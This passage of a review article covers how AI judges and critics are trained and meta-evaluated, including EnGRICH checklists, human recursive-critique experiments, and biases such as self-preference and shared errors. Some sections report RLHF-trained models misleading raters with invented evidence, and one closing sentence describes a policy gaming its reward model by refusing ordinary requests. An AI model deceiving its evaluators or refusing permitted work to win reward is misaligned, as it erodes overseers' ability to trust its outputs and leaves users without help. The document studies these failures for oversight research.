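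For each pair, NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. The remaining ratings agree closely, partly because of this filtering, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. NVIDIA also removed pairs that seemed too subjective. The training data therefore includes few cases where informed people strongly disagree, though such cases are common in open-ended work.

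### Rewarding a judge for giving people's reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to split each human critique into separate points, leaving out vague ones. They then rewarded a judge for making the same points. Later work calls this method RC-GRPO, where "RC" stands for "rationale consistency".

One example shows what a critique's points add to its preference. A user wanted advertisements for "Tips" of at most 100 characters. The human critic preferred answer B and made four points: answer A never named Tips, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, also chose B. o3 gave three of the four points, but o3-mini gave none. It praised B's emoji and credited B for labeling its advertisements "Under 100 Characters", without checking A's length.

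RC-GRPO multiplies the outcome reward by *average precision*, a measure from information retrieval that depends on the order of the judge's reasons. At each reason that matches a human point, a program calculates the share of reasons so far that match. It adds these shares and divides by the number of human points. Suppose there are four human points and the judge gives three reasons. If the first and third reasons match, the result is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the second and third match, it is (1/2 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.29. The reward is higher when matching reasons come first, but a false reason at the end of the list does not lower it.

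Before training, the judge recovered 25.1% of the human points on HelpSteer3. Training on verdicts alone lowered this to 21.1%, while RC-GRPO raised it to 37.2%. Verdict training also raised the share of the judge's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other, from 17.8% to 62.0%. On creative writing, where different annotators had written the critiques, RC-GRPO raised the share of human points recovered only from 23.9% to 25.3%. Its main benefit there was avoiding the drop to 16.8% that came with verdict training.

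RC-GRPO needs a human critique for every training pair. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues measured how often judges are right for bad reasons. They also describe RM-NLHF, a method that needs human critiques for only some pairs. A model picks out the core arguments in the human's critique and the judge's, and a judge with the right verdict earns a bonus if the two sets overlap enough. A second model, MetaRM, learns from these pairs to predict the reward for pairs without a human critique.

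The human critique makes the rating much more reliable. On 49 examples that the researchers labeled, GPT-5 mini correctly decided whether a critique was sound 49% of the time unaided, and 86% of the time when it compared core arguments with a human critique. MetaRM has no human critique to compare against on new pairs, and it has to keep learning during training because the judge's writing style changes. However, leaving the bonus out where human critiques were missing produced a worse judge than using outcome rewards throughout, which the researchers attribute to conflicting rewards.

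*R-Align* uses a stricter rule, under which the judge earns 1 if its verdict is right and its explanation captures the main reasons in a reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. This method used less human input, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and had human comments only for HelpSteer3. For the other training pairs, it was told which answer was better and wrote the reasons itself.

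Even so, the rule helped. On HelpSteer3, training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised the share of its correct verdicts that had unsound explanations from 40.0% to 46.9%, while R-Align lowered it to 29.2%. Policies trained with the R-Align judge averaged 61.7 points on eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for those trained with the verdict-only judge. Matching against one reference can still penalize a judge that gives a different good reason, but *R-Align* answers that strong models rarely fail the match. This is only partly reassuring, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the references and decided what matched them, and other strong models may reason as it does.

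### EnGRICH and its checklists

RM-NLHF and R-Align reduce each comparison of critiques to a number. From that number, a judge can learn that its critique was poor but not what the critique missed. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a method that keeps the individual points and uses them both to score critiques and to help the judge correct itself. It works in four steps.

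1. **Turn human critiques into checklists.** Qwen3.7-Max, a large model from Alibaba, converts each human critique into a short list of *key points*. Each key point makes one specific claim about one of the answers.
2. **Train a checklist writer.** A smaller model learns to write the same checklist after reading only the prompt and the two answers. It sees neither the human critique nor the preferred answer.
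3. **Train a checker.** Another model reads a checklist and one of the judge's critiques, then labels each key point as matched, missing or incorrect. Qwen3.7-Max provides the labels it learns from.
4. **Train the judge.** The judge writes eight critiques of each pair, each ending in a verdict. The checker compares them with a new checklist, and GRPO trains the judge on the resulting rewards.

Li and colleagues use the name MetaCritic for the checklist writer and the checker together. Both are versions of the judge's base model. After training, the judge can run without them.

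#### Scoring a critique with Keypoint-F1

Suppose a judge compares two functions that should remove negative numbers from a list. Answer A is `remove_negatives` from the first section, which deletes items while looping over the list. Answer B is the correct one-line version. The judge prefers B and writes:

"Answer A deletes items during the loop, so it skips some and returns [-2, 3] for [-1, -2, 3]. It also crashes on an empty list. Answer B returns a new list and leaves the original unchanged, but it drops zeros."

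An invented checklist for this pair might have five key points.

| Key point | Label |
|---|---|
| A skips items because it deletes during the loop. | Matched |
| A returns [-2, 3] for [-1, -2, 3]. | Matched |
| A changes the user's original list. | Missing |
| B returns a new list and leaves the original unchanged. | Matched |
| B correctly keeps zeros. | Incorrect |

*Keypoint-F1* combines precision and recall. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points,

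precision = m / (m + e) = 3/4

recall = m / (m + u + e) = 3/5

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e) = 6/9 = 0.67

An incorrect point lowers the score more than a missing one. If the judge had not mentioned zeros, that point would count as missing and the score would be 6/8 = 0.75. If it had correctly stated that B keeps zeros, the score would be 8/9 = 0.89.

The false claim that A crashes on an empty list does not affect the score, because no key point is about empty lists. DeepSeek's meta-verifier would have penalized it. A judge trained on Keypoint-F1 could in principle invent any number of faults without lowering its score, as long as they didn't contradict the checklist. There is no sign that this happened. The trained judge's critiques were about as long as those from other methods, and they agreed better with human critiques on a separate measure that does count extra claims.

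The full reward is 1 + 0.5 × Keypoint-F1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for output in the wrong format. The critique above would get 1.33. Since Keypoint-F1 can't be negative, a right verdict always gets more than a wrong one, regardless of the quality of the critiques.

#### When all eight verdicts are the same

As with J1, the judge learns nothing from a pair under an outcome reward when its verdicts are all right or all wrong. With Keypoint-F1, it can still learn when all eight verdicts are right, because better critiques earn more, but not when all eight are wrong, because they all earn 0.

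For these cases, EnGRICH picks one of the eight critiques at random and shows it to the judge with the checklist and the checker's labels, and the judge revises its assessment. EnGRICH doesn't show the judge which answer people preferred, so it can't just switch its choice to match. If the new verdict is right, the revision replaces the old assessment. With a Keypoint-F1 of 0.67, the revision would score 1.33 and the group's average would be 0.17. The revision would be 1.17 above the average and the other seven 0.17 below it, so the pair now affects training.

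Training then makes the judge more likely to give the revised assessment when it sees only the prompt and the two answers, so it can learn to reach the same conclusion without the checklist. Some revisions will reach the right verdict by luck, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a right verdict doesn't guarantee that the revised critique has better evidence.

#### Pairs without a human critique

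The checklist writer needs only the prompt and the answers, so it can produce a checklist for any pair. But its examples all come from HelpSteer3, and a checklist for a short story needs different points from one for a math solution. The checklist writer therefore keeps learning while the judge trains.

For each new pair, it writes four checklists, and the checker scores the judge's eight critiques against every one of them. A good checklist should give higher scores to critiques that end in the right verdict. Its reward is the average of

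log[1 / (1 + exp(−(q_i − q_j)))]

over all pairs of critiques in which critique i has the right verdict and critique j the wrong one. Here q is a critique's Keypoint-F1 under that checklist, and the expression is the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry formula. For HelpSteer3 pairs, the checklist should also rank critiques with the same verdict as the checklist based on the human critique would.

On the new pairs, then, only the known verdict guides the checklist writer. A false or superficial key point still earns a reward if critiques that mention it tend to reach the right verdict, so training the checklist writer can have the same weakness as training a critic on outcome rewards. In samples that GPT-5.5 checked, though, this stage of training increased the share of checklists whose points were all correct, so the checklists seem to have improved overall.

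With eight critiques and four checklists, the method requires up to 32 checks per pair, or up to about 1.9 million for the 60,000 pairs in the main experiment.

### How well the judges performed

The training data was 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 pairs with only a verdict label. The label-only pairs covered general questions, mathematics, code, safety, instruction following and writing. Li and colleagues trained judges from two base models and averaged the judges' scores on seven benchmarks.

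| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| DPO | 65.8 | 66.9 |
| Outcome reward | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RC-GRPO | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

EnGRICH scored highest on every benchmark with both models. With Qwen3-4B, its advantage over the outcome reward was largest on HREF, which tests instruction following (62.6 against 56.2), and WQ-Arena, which tests judgments of writing (61.2 against 56.1). It was smallest on RM-Bench, at 1.3 points. This pattern loosely fits Hong and colleagues' finding that people's explanations help most when correctness alone doesn't decide the verdict.

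The earlier methods did surprisingly badly here, and RM-NLHF fell slightly below the outcome reward on Gemma3-12B. Li and colleagues retrained both methods, with different base models and less data than the original RM-NLHF work used. RC-GRPO could use only the 12,000 pairs with critiques, so its tie with the outcome reward on Qwen3-4B is a better result than it looks in the table.

#### Which parts mattered

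The next table shows the results of removing parts of EnGRICH. The benchmark columns show averages of the seven published scores. A correct verdict counts as poorly supported if GPT-5.5 found too little overlap between the judge's core arguments and the human ones.

| Version | Benchmarks, Qwen3-4B | Poorly supported, Qwen3-4B | Benchmarks, Gemma3-12B | Poorly supported, Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
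| Complete | 69.2 | 28.1% | 70.3 | 17.1% |
| No critique reward | 66.9 | 34.2% | 68.2 | 25.8% |
| No revisions | 68.3 | 30.5% | 69.3 | 19.9% |
| Checklist writer stops learning after step 2 | 66.2 | 33.9% | 66.7 | 23.0% |
| Outcome reward only on the 48,000 pairs | 67.2 | 32.7% | 67.4 | 22.1% |

Removing the critique reward lowered the quality of the critiques the most. It also reduced benchmark scores by more than two points, so rewarding good reasons seems to have improved the verdicts as well.

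Stopping the checklist writer's training early caused the largest loss on the benchmarks. It removed nearly all of EnGRICH's advantage over the outcome reward on Qwen3-4B, and left EnGRICH below the outcome reward on Gemma3-12B. Checklists learned from human critiques alone evidently didn't transfer well to other kinds of tasks. The checklist writer had to adapt to those tasks, where it learned only from verdict labels.

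Li and colleagues kept all 60,000 verdict labels and compared training with 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 human critiques. More critiques led to higher benchmark scores, better critiques from the judge and more accurate checklists, and even the smaller sets helped. The checker was already accurate without this training and improved only slightly, so a model without it might do that job. The experiment did not test more than 12,000 critiques, so it is unclear how much further the judge would improve.

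#### Training policies with the judges

The researchers also used the Gemma-based judges to train a small policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the judge compared them in a tournament that eliminated an answer after two losses. An answer's final rank determined its reward, from 1 for first place to 0 for last.

| Judge used in training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
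|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Outcome reward | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| RC-GRPO | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

IFEval is the most informative of these tests because a program can check whether a response follows its instructions, such as a minimum length, while the other two benchmarks rely on model judges. Only the policy trained with EnGRICH's judge improved on IFEval.

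Training lasted only 100 steps, which may be too few for a policy to learn to exploit its judge.

### How much of the improvement came from people

People wrote the 12,000 critiques, but the judge never trained directly on their words. Qwen3.7-Max extracted the points from each critique and labeled the checker's examples. If Qwen3.7-Max misread a comment or added a point of its own, the smaller models were trained on that mistake as if it were human judgment.

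This also makes the experiment with 0 to 12,000 critiques harder to interpret. With no human critiques, the checklist writer and the checker also got no examples from Qwen3.7-Max. Each increase therefore added both human opinions and examples from a much larger model. R-Align's results suggest that such examples can help even when a model has to supply the reasons itself. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask Qwen3.7-Max to write checklists for the same 12,000 pairs from the verdict labels alone, then compare the resulting judge with EnGRICH's.

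A model, GPT-5.5, also graded the quality of the critiques by comparing them with the human ones. This is more reliable than asking for its unaided opinion, but GPT-5.5 still decided what counted as a match. By its count, the trained judges were far from reproducing people's reasons. On pairs that all the compared judges got right, the overlap between EnGRICH's points and the human ones was only 18.2 out of 100 for Qwen3-4B and 19.4 for Gemma3-12B. Some of the unmatched points may be sound reasons that the annotators, limited to 50 words, didn't mention.

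That limit may also help explain why imitating the human critiques raised Gemma3-12B's average by 2.1 points but lowered Qwen3-4B's by 1.5. A comment of one or two sentences records the annotator's conclusions but leaves out most of the checking behind them. A small model that learns to write equally short comments may lose some of the reasoning it needs to reach the right verdict. A checklist instead rewards the model for covering the same points in its own way.

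## Human and model meta-evaluators compared

The systems described so far differ in who rated the evaluations, what the rater could compare them with, and whether anyone outside the training process checked the result.

| System | Who rated the evaluations | Reference for the rating | Check from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2022 summary critics | Labelers | The original passage | People who had planted flaws judged the critiques |
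| CriticGPT | Contractors | A description of the planted bug, for much of the data | Other contractors compared critiques without knowing who wrote them |
| Meta-Rewarding | The model in training | General scoring rules | Human rankings and GPT-4's choices, for verdicts only |
| J1 | A program that read only the verdict | A label for the better answer | Benchmarks, for verdicts only |
| Critics trained on revisions | A model that compared revised answers with the originals | The original answer | Known answers, test programs and a small human comparison |
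| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Experts, then a model trained on their scores | Experts' scores | Experts graded contest proofs, but published no scores for the final analyses |
| EnGRICH | A model | Checklists drawn from human critiques | Benchmarks, and GPT-5.5's comparison with human critiques |

Outside raters judged the critiques of only three of these systems: OpenAI's two projects and the critics trained on revisions. For the others, outside checks covered verdicts, proofs or a policy's answers. Any evidence that these systems' written reasons improved comes mostly from models.

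### Cost, speed and consistency

Models are much cheaper and faster than people. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity and detail. The models considered one quality at a time and read each pair in both orders, which took 182.7 million calls. At one minute per comparison, a person would need about 1,500 years of full-time work to do the same. The human part of the study had seven raters and 23 pairs.

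Human ratings are especially expensive when the rater has to check something instead of just stating a preference. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid $3 for each correct judgment of an answer about a long story, with a three-minute limit. For programs, they allowed ten minutes and paid up to $9. At that rate, 10,000 judgments of programs could cost $90,000.

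Inconsistency is also easier to find in a model than in a person. A program can show a model the same two answers in the opposite order, or ask it to score them separately, and see whether the verdict changes. This works less well with people, who may judge better the second time because they remember the question. For this reason, Wen, Zhong and colleagues never showed a rater the same question twice.

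*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used such tests to train a judge. The judge first learned to apply written scoring rules. It was then trained with DPO to ignore changes in the order, length or format of the answers, and finally with GRPO, which rewarded it for reaching the same conclusion whether it scored answers separately or compared them. Agreement with human annotations on the PandaLM benchmark rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the GRPO stage, agreement was 74.5%, so training for consistency seems to have helped a little.

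Consistency is not accuracy, however. A judge that always missed the bug in `remove_negatives` would pass every one of these tests.

### Whether a critique is easier to check than an answer

All of these systems depend to some extent on the assumption that an evaluation is easier to check than the work it evaluates. Wen and colleagues tested a version of this assumption with 32 people who had bachelor's degrees, most of them experienced annotators. The test used five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams.

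1. **Answer.** A person answered the question and explained the choice.
2. **Critique.** A person read two of these answers, assessed them and gave their own answer.
3. **Critique of critiques.** A person read the two answers and two critiques of them, assessed the critiques and gave their own answer.

Each step had a time limit of 20 minutes, and the researchers measured how often the final answer was right. Someone at the third step benefits from the work of four others, so a fair comparison has to give the alternatives equal effort. If each answer or critique counts as one unit, a critique of critiques uses five units: two answers, two critiques and the critique of critiques itself. Two alternatives take the same effort: a vote among five separate answers, or two answers and a vote among three critiques of them.

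| Questions | One answer | One critique | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

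Accuracy rose at every step on all five sets. On all five, people were also more confident in a critique of critiques than in an answer, and on four they spent less time on it. In Chinese reading, the average time fell from 17.8 to 10.3 minutes. These results support the idea that the later steps are easier.

A critique of critiques scored only zero to four percentage points higher than a vote of three critiques, which takes an equal amount of work. Each question is worth 1.6 points, so the largest difference is fewer than three questions. Most of the improvement came from the first critique.

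The experiment also measured something slightly different from meta-evaluation, because the researchers scored people's answers to the exam question rather than their judgments of the critiques. A person could misjudge both critiques and still choose the right option. People did more than count opinions, since their answers were more accurate than a simple vote of everything they had read (90.6% against 81.3% in mathematics). But a direct test would have people judge whether each critique is valid and compare those judgments with known errors.

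For two of the sets, the researchers added another level where people assessed critiques of critiques. Accuracy rose to 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics. The best vote with equal effort reached 63.3% and 91.2%, or about two fewer correct answers in each case.

#### People checking a model's critiques

In a second experiment, the same people checked two Qwen2.5 models' work on harder mathematics and English questions. The models wrote the answers, the critiques and the critiques of critiques, and a person assessed the last thing the model had written.

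| Questions and model | Person alone | Model's answers | Person, after answers | Person, after critiques | Person, after critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

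People did much better after reading the model's answers than they did alone, but much of that improvement came from the model. In English, their accuracy rose from 34.4% to 67.2% with the larger model's help. The model alone was right 65.6% of the time, so their judgment added 1.6 points, or one question. In the other three settings it added five to seven points, which is better evidence that people can supervise a model that outperforms them.

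The extra levels helped less reliably. Reading critiques worked better than reading answers in three of the four settings, but reading critiques of critiques worked worse than reading critiques in three of the four. With 64 questions per setting, many of these differences could be due to chance. Wen and colleagues conclude that recursive critique is a promising way to supervise stronger models, but the results support one level of critique much better than a long chain.

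They also left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. This suits an experiment on critiques, because identical answers leave little to compare, but it also excludes the cases where oversight matters most, in which the model makes the same mistake every time.

Models gained much less from criticizing themselves. When Qwen2.5-14B read one correct and one incorrect answer, its critique reached the right answer 55.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it did so only 1.1% of the time. The next two levels did no better when both of their inputs were wrong, at 1.6% and 1.3%. This shows that extra levels can repeat a mistake instead of correcting it, though Qwen2.5-14B is a small model from 2024 and current models may correct more such errors.

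### How people come to approve wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied how training a model for approval affects its human raters. They used RLHF to train one model to answer questions about stories and another to write programs, and had people judge the outputs before and after. In the story task, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and 35 raters had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people around fifteen minutes to read, so raters had to rely heavily on the argument. Ten students judged the programs and could run them.

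After RLHF, raters approved more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more correct. With a reward model trained on general human preferences, the share of wrong answers to story questions that raters approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With one trained for this task, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and raters misjudged 58.5% of all answers, which is worse than guessing. For wrong programs, the approval rate rose by 18 percentage points. Raters reported arguments with cherry-picked or invented evidence, and programs that were hard to read but passed the raters' own tests.

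For a while this was the standard evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) later reported serious problems in the training code. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to determine the answer, and it never gave the reward models the stories. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can increase its reward only by sounding correct.

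Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model learned so little about the task, but it may not explain everything else that went wrong. The original team defended the limited information as a realistic imitation of hurried raters, although their paper had not mentioned it.

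The correction included no new human ratings and did not rerun the programming task, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The measurements of people still stand. Raters with three minutes approved most of the wrong answers that came with a persuasive argument. But the 2024 experiment no longer shows that a well-built RLHF process produces such arguments. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

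A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), offers similar evidence. It reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a product-marketing test, RLHF also substantially increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. The study did not measure how often this language caused people to miss errors.

None of these experiments trained a critic, but training one carries a similar danger. A complaint can be persuasive and false, and the rater may have even less time to check it than to check the work. A description of a planted bug, like the one CriticGPT's raters had, does little to help raters recognize such complaints.

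### Whether models favor their own work

A model that rates evaluations may prefer its own. This preference is hard to measure because a strong model's work may really be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that simple comparisons can confuse quality with bias. A weak judge may also approve its own wrong answer just because the question is hard.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a baseline that accounts for hard questions. The paper compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer by another model of similar ability, and counts only the difference as self-preference. If a judge chose its own wrong answers 40% of the time and the other model's 35% of the time, its self-preference would be five percentage points.

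Even careful studies disagree about how common the bias is. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical evaluation, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the ranks outside judges give it. Models ranked their own answers higher even when they did not know who had written them. Revealing the names reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding them would not have been much of a safeguard. Removing the scoring rules did not weaken the bias, and models favored answers from their own family by about the same amount.

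By contrast, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference in a blind test, and even a small effect in the opposite direction. Their judges scored selections instead of generated text, which removed most stylistic clues. When selections were labeled, however, the judges gave higher scores to those labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as another's, whoever had made them.

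These results are compatible if models mainly favor a familiar way of writing, though familiarity may not explain everything. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sorted outputs by how predictable each judge found the text. Among the most predictable outputs, judges still favored their own on programming tasks, with a ratio of 1.48 (1 means no bias), but the ratio on health questions was only 1.03. For programs that a judge recognized as its own, the ratio was 1.88.

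In Meta-Rewarding, the same model writes both judgments being compared, so simple self-preference can't determine which one wins, though a preference for familiar phrasing still could. Self-preference is a bigger concern when a developer uses one model to compare critiques from several models, or to compare a model's critiques with human ones.

Adding a meta-judge does not by itself remove such biases. Silva and colleagues describe work by Ma and colleagues on how meta-judges respond to the position and length of judgments, to written reasoning and to majority opinion. Meta-judges handled these influences about as consistently as single judges, with a modest improvement for position.

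### Errors that raters share

Choosing a rater from another company may reduce self-preference, but the new rater can still make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Their measure builds on an older one called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

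Two models "agree" on a question here when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by accounting for each model's confidence.

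The researchers then had nine models judge answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation arises because good judges resemble good models, but a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41%.

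Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate models had more mistakes in common, even after an adjustment for chance. The study tested models from early 2025 or before on multiple-choice questions, so the trend may not hold for written critiques by current models. In a much smaller example from 2026, the jury of models from three companies overrated the same two olympiad proofs.

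Shared errors weaken the common practice of asking several raters and taking a vote. Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two are right is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

If the three raters always err together, the majority is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single rater. The middle row below is for the case where the three share one verdict half the time and decide independently otherwise.

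| How the raters err | Majority is right | All three agree | A unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 78.4% | 37.0% | 92.7% |
| Together in half of all cases | 74.2% | 68.5% | 76.1% |
| Always together | 70.0% | 100% | 70.0% |

The last column matters more for training than the first, because developers often treat agreement as a sign that a label is safe to use. With independent raters, about one unanimous verdict in fourteen is wrong. With raters who share half their verdicts, almost one in four is wrong, and the raters agree nearly twice as often. Adding more raters would not solve this. In the middle row, even an unlimited number could not raise the majority's accuracy above 85%, because the shared half of the verdicts would still be right only 70% of the time.

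People also make the same mistakes as each other. In the programming task of Wen, Zhong and colleagues, two raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63, but a rater's verdict correlated at only 0.49 with whether the program worked. If raters made independent mistakes, their verdicts should correlate at about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. The much higher figure suggests that they often missed the same bugs. In a pilot study, raters typically wrote two or three simple tests per program and avoided large or complicated inputs, so most of them would have missed a bug that appeared only on such inputs.

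A rater is therefore best paired with a person or model that makes different mistakes. Goel and colleagues found some support for this when they fine-tuned stronger models on the labels of weaker ones. The stronger models improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. This relation weakened but remained after they controlled for the difference in accuracy.

### Seeing a quality and deciding how much it matters

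Raters also disagree when no one is mistaken. Two people could agree about every claim in the two critiques of `remove_negatives` and still choose differently, because one cares more about missed bugs and the other about false alarms.

Cao and colleagues separate these steps in model judges. They call the comparison of two answers on a particular quality *perception*, and the importance a judge gives to that quality *prioritization*. Each of the 21 models chose the better answer in every pair and separately compared the answers on the 87 qualities. The researchers then looked for weights that best predicted each judge's choices:

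P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)))

Each d records which answer has more of one quality, w is the weight of that quality, and b is a constant. Reward models use the same logistic function.

To apply it to the two critiques, set b to 0 and let d be +1 for "finds the serious bug", where A does better, and −1 for "makes only true claims", where B does better. A judge with weights of 2 and 0.5 would prefer A with a probability of 82%. With weights of 1 and 2, the probability falls to 27% for the same critiques.

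Judges mostly agreed when they compared answers on a single quality, even if they disagreed about which answer was better overall. Two judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of these comparisons, against 91.9% for two who chose the same winner. In one pair of answers about home workouts, 19 judges split eight to eleven on the better answer. All 19 found the second answer more specific, and all 18 who gave a stable verdict on insight found the first more insightful. The weight each judge gave to each quality was stable, but the weights differed considerably between judges. One Gemma model, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

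The 85.9% figure somewhat overstates the agreement. It excludes two judges with severe position bias and every comparison in which a judge's verdict changed when the order of the answers changed. It also averages over qualities that are easy and hard to assess. When judges chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time about which answer was more harmful, but only 66.0% of the time about which final answer was more correct and 64.2% about factual accuracy. Perception is therefore still a large part of the problem on questions of fact, which matter most in a critique of code or a proof.

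Seven human raters showed a similar pattern. On 21 pairs that models had disagreed about, the raters agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on single qualities 92.8% of the time. The researchers chose the pairs and only two or three qualities for each, so this result illustrates the pattern more than it measures people in general.

Prioritization was easy to change. Cao and colleagues kept every judge's comparisons fixed and learned new weights from each data set's labels. Some labels came from people and others from models or benchmarks. On new pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Without one benchmark that had obvious differences in style, the gain was 4.0 points instead of 5.5. With 256 labels per data set, new weights worked better than fine-tuning for all four judges tested, but with all the training data, fine-tuning worked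 better for three of them.

The study compared answers rather than critiques. If its results carry over, a developer who disagrees with a model's ratings of critiques could correct the model's priorities instead of replacing it, perhaps with only a few hundred human choices. Changing those priorities wouldn't fix a factual error, such as wrongly accepting that a function crashes on an empty list.

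### Dividing the work between people and models

Several systems already divide meta-evaluation between humans and models. EnGRICH, for example, has experts write down points once and models check many critiques against them, which saves scarce expert time. This can make even a weak verifier such as gpt-oss-120b a reliable rater, but only where experts have written notes.

*JudgeProfile* suggests another way to divide the work, in which models compare critiques on one quality at a time and people decide how much each quality should count. This suits style, length and tone, and perhaps the trade-off between missed bugs and false alarms. To check whether a claim is true, the developer would still want a test, a reference or an expert.

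In a third arrangement, models rate everything and only doubtful cases go to people. Silva and colleagues describe a panel of models that scores judgments and discards those below a threshold. Li and colleagues (a different Li from EnGRICH's) developed the panel, which raised precision on JudgeBench by more than 15%. DeepSeek's labeling process handled unclear cases similarly.

Models are not always uncertain when they are wrong, so this arrangement misses some errors. If a person who is always right settles every split verdict among the three raters from before, the person reviews fewer cases and misses more errors as the raters' mistakes overlap more. If the raters err independently, the person reviews 63% of cases, and 2.7% of all cases get a wrong label without review. If the raters share half their verdicts, those figures are 31.5% and 16.4%. If they always err together, the person reviews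 nothing and 30% of labels are wrong.

A developer who sends split verdicts to people should therefore also have them check a random sample of the unanimous ones. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate an error rate of 24% to within about four percentage points. Checking it would cost at most $3,600 at the $9 per program that Wen, Zhong and colleagues paid for judging. Under DeepSeek's rules, such a sample would be most useful for proofs in which no analysis found a fault, since those enter the training data as correct.

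The people who check the sample may also miss errors. Planted errors, which OpenAI used to train and test critics, can measure how often this happens. If the checkers catch 60% of planted errors and report that 12% of the other labels are wrong, the real rate is probably nearer 20%. This assumes that planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones and that the checkers raise no false alarms.

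### Who rates the rater

A meta-evaluator can be wrong, so a developer could add another evaluator to rate its ratings, and another above that, but has to stop somewhere. Another level is worth adding only if it contributes knowledge that the level below lacked or makes different mistakes. The meta-judge in Meta-Rewarding contributed no knowledge that the judge lacked, and its mistakes were no different from the judge's.

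One reason to leave the final evaluation to people is that some questions, such as how many false alarms to accept for each real bug, depend entirely on what people want. Somebody has to choose the standards a model applies, and Cao and colleagues point out that better perception does not settle whose standards a judge should follow.

People are also harder to fool in some ways than a fixed model that supplies rewards. A policy can easily try millions of answers against a model judge, and training reinforces whichever ones score well. One policy learned this way to get top scores by refusing ordinary requests, such as writing an essay, which the person asking would have noticed.

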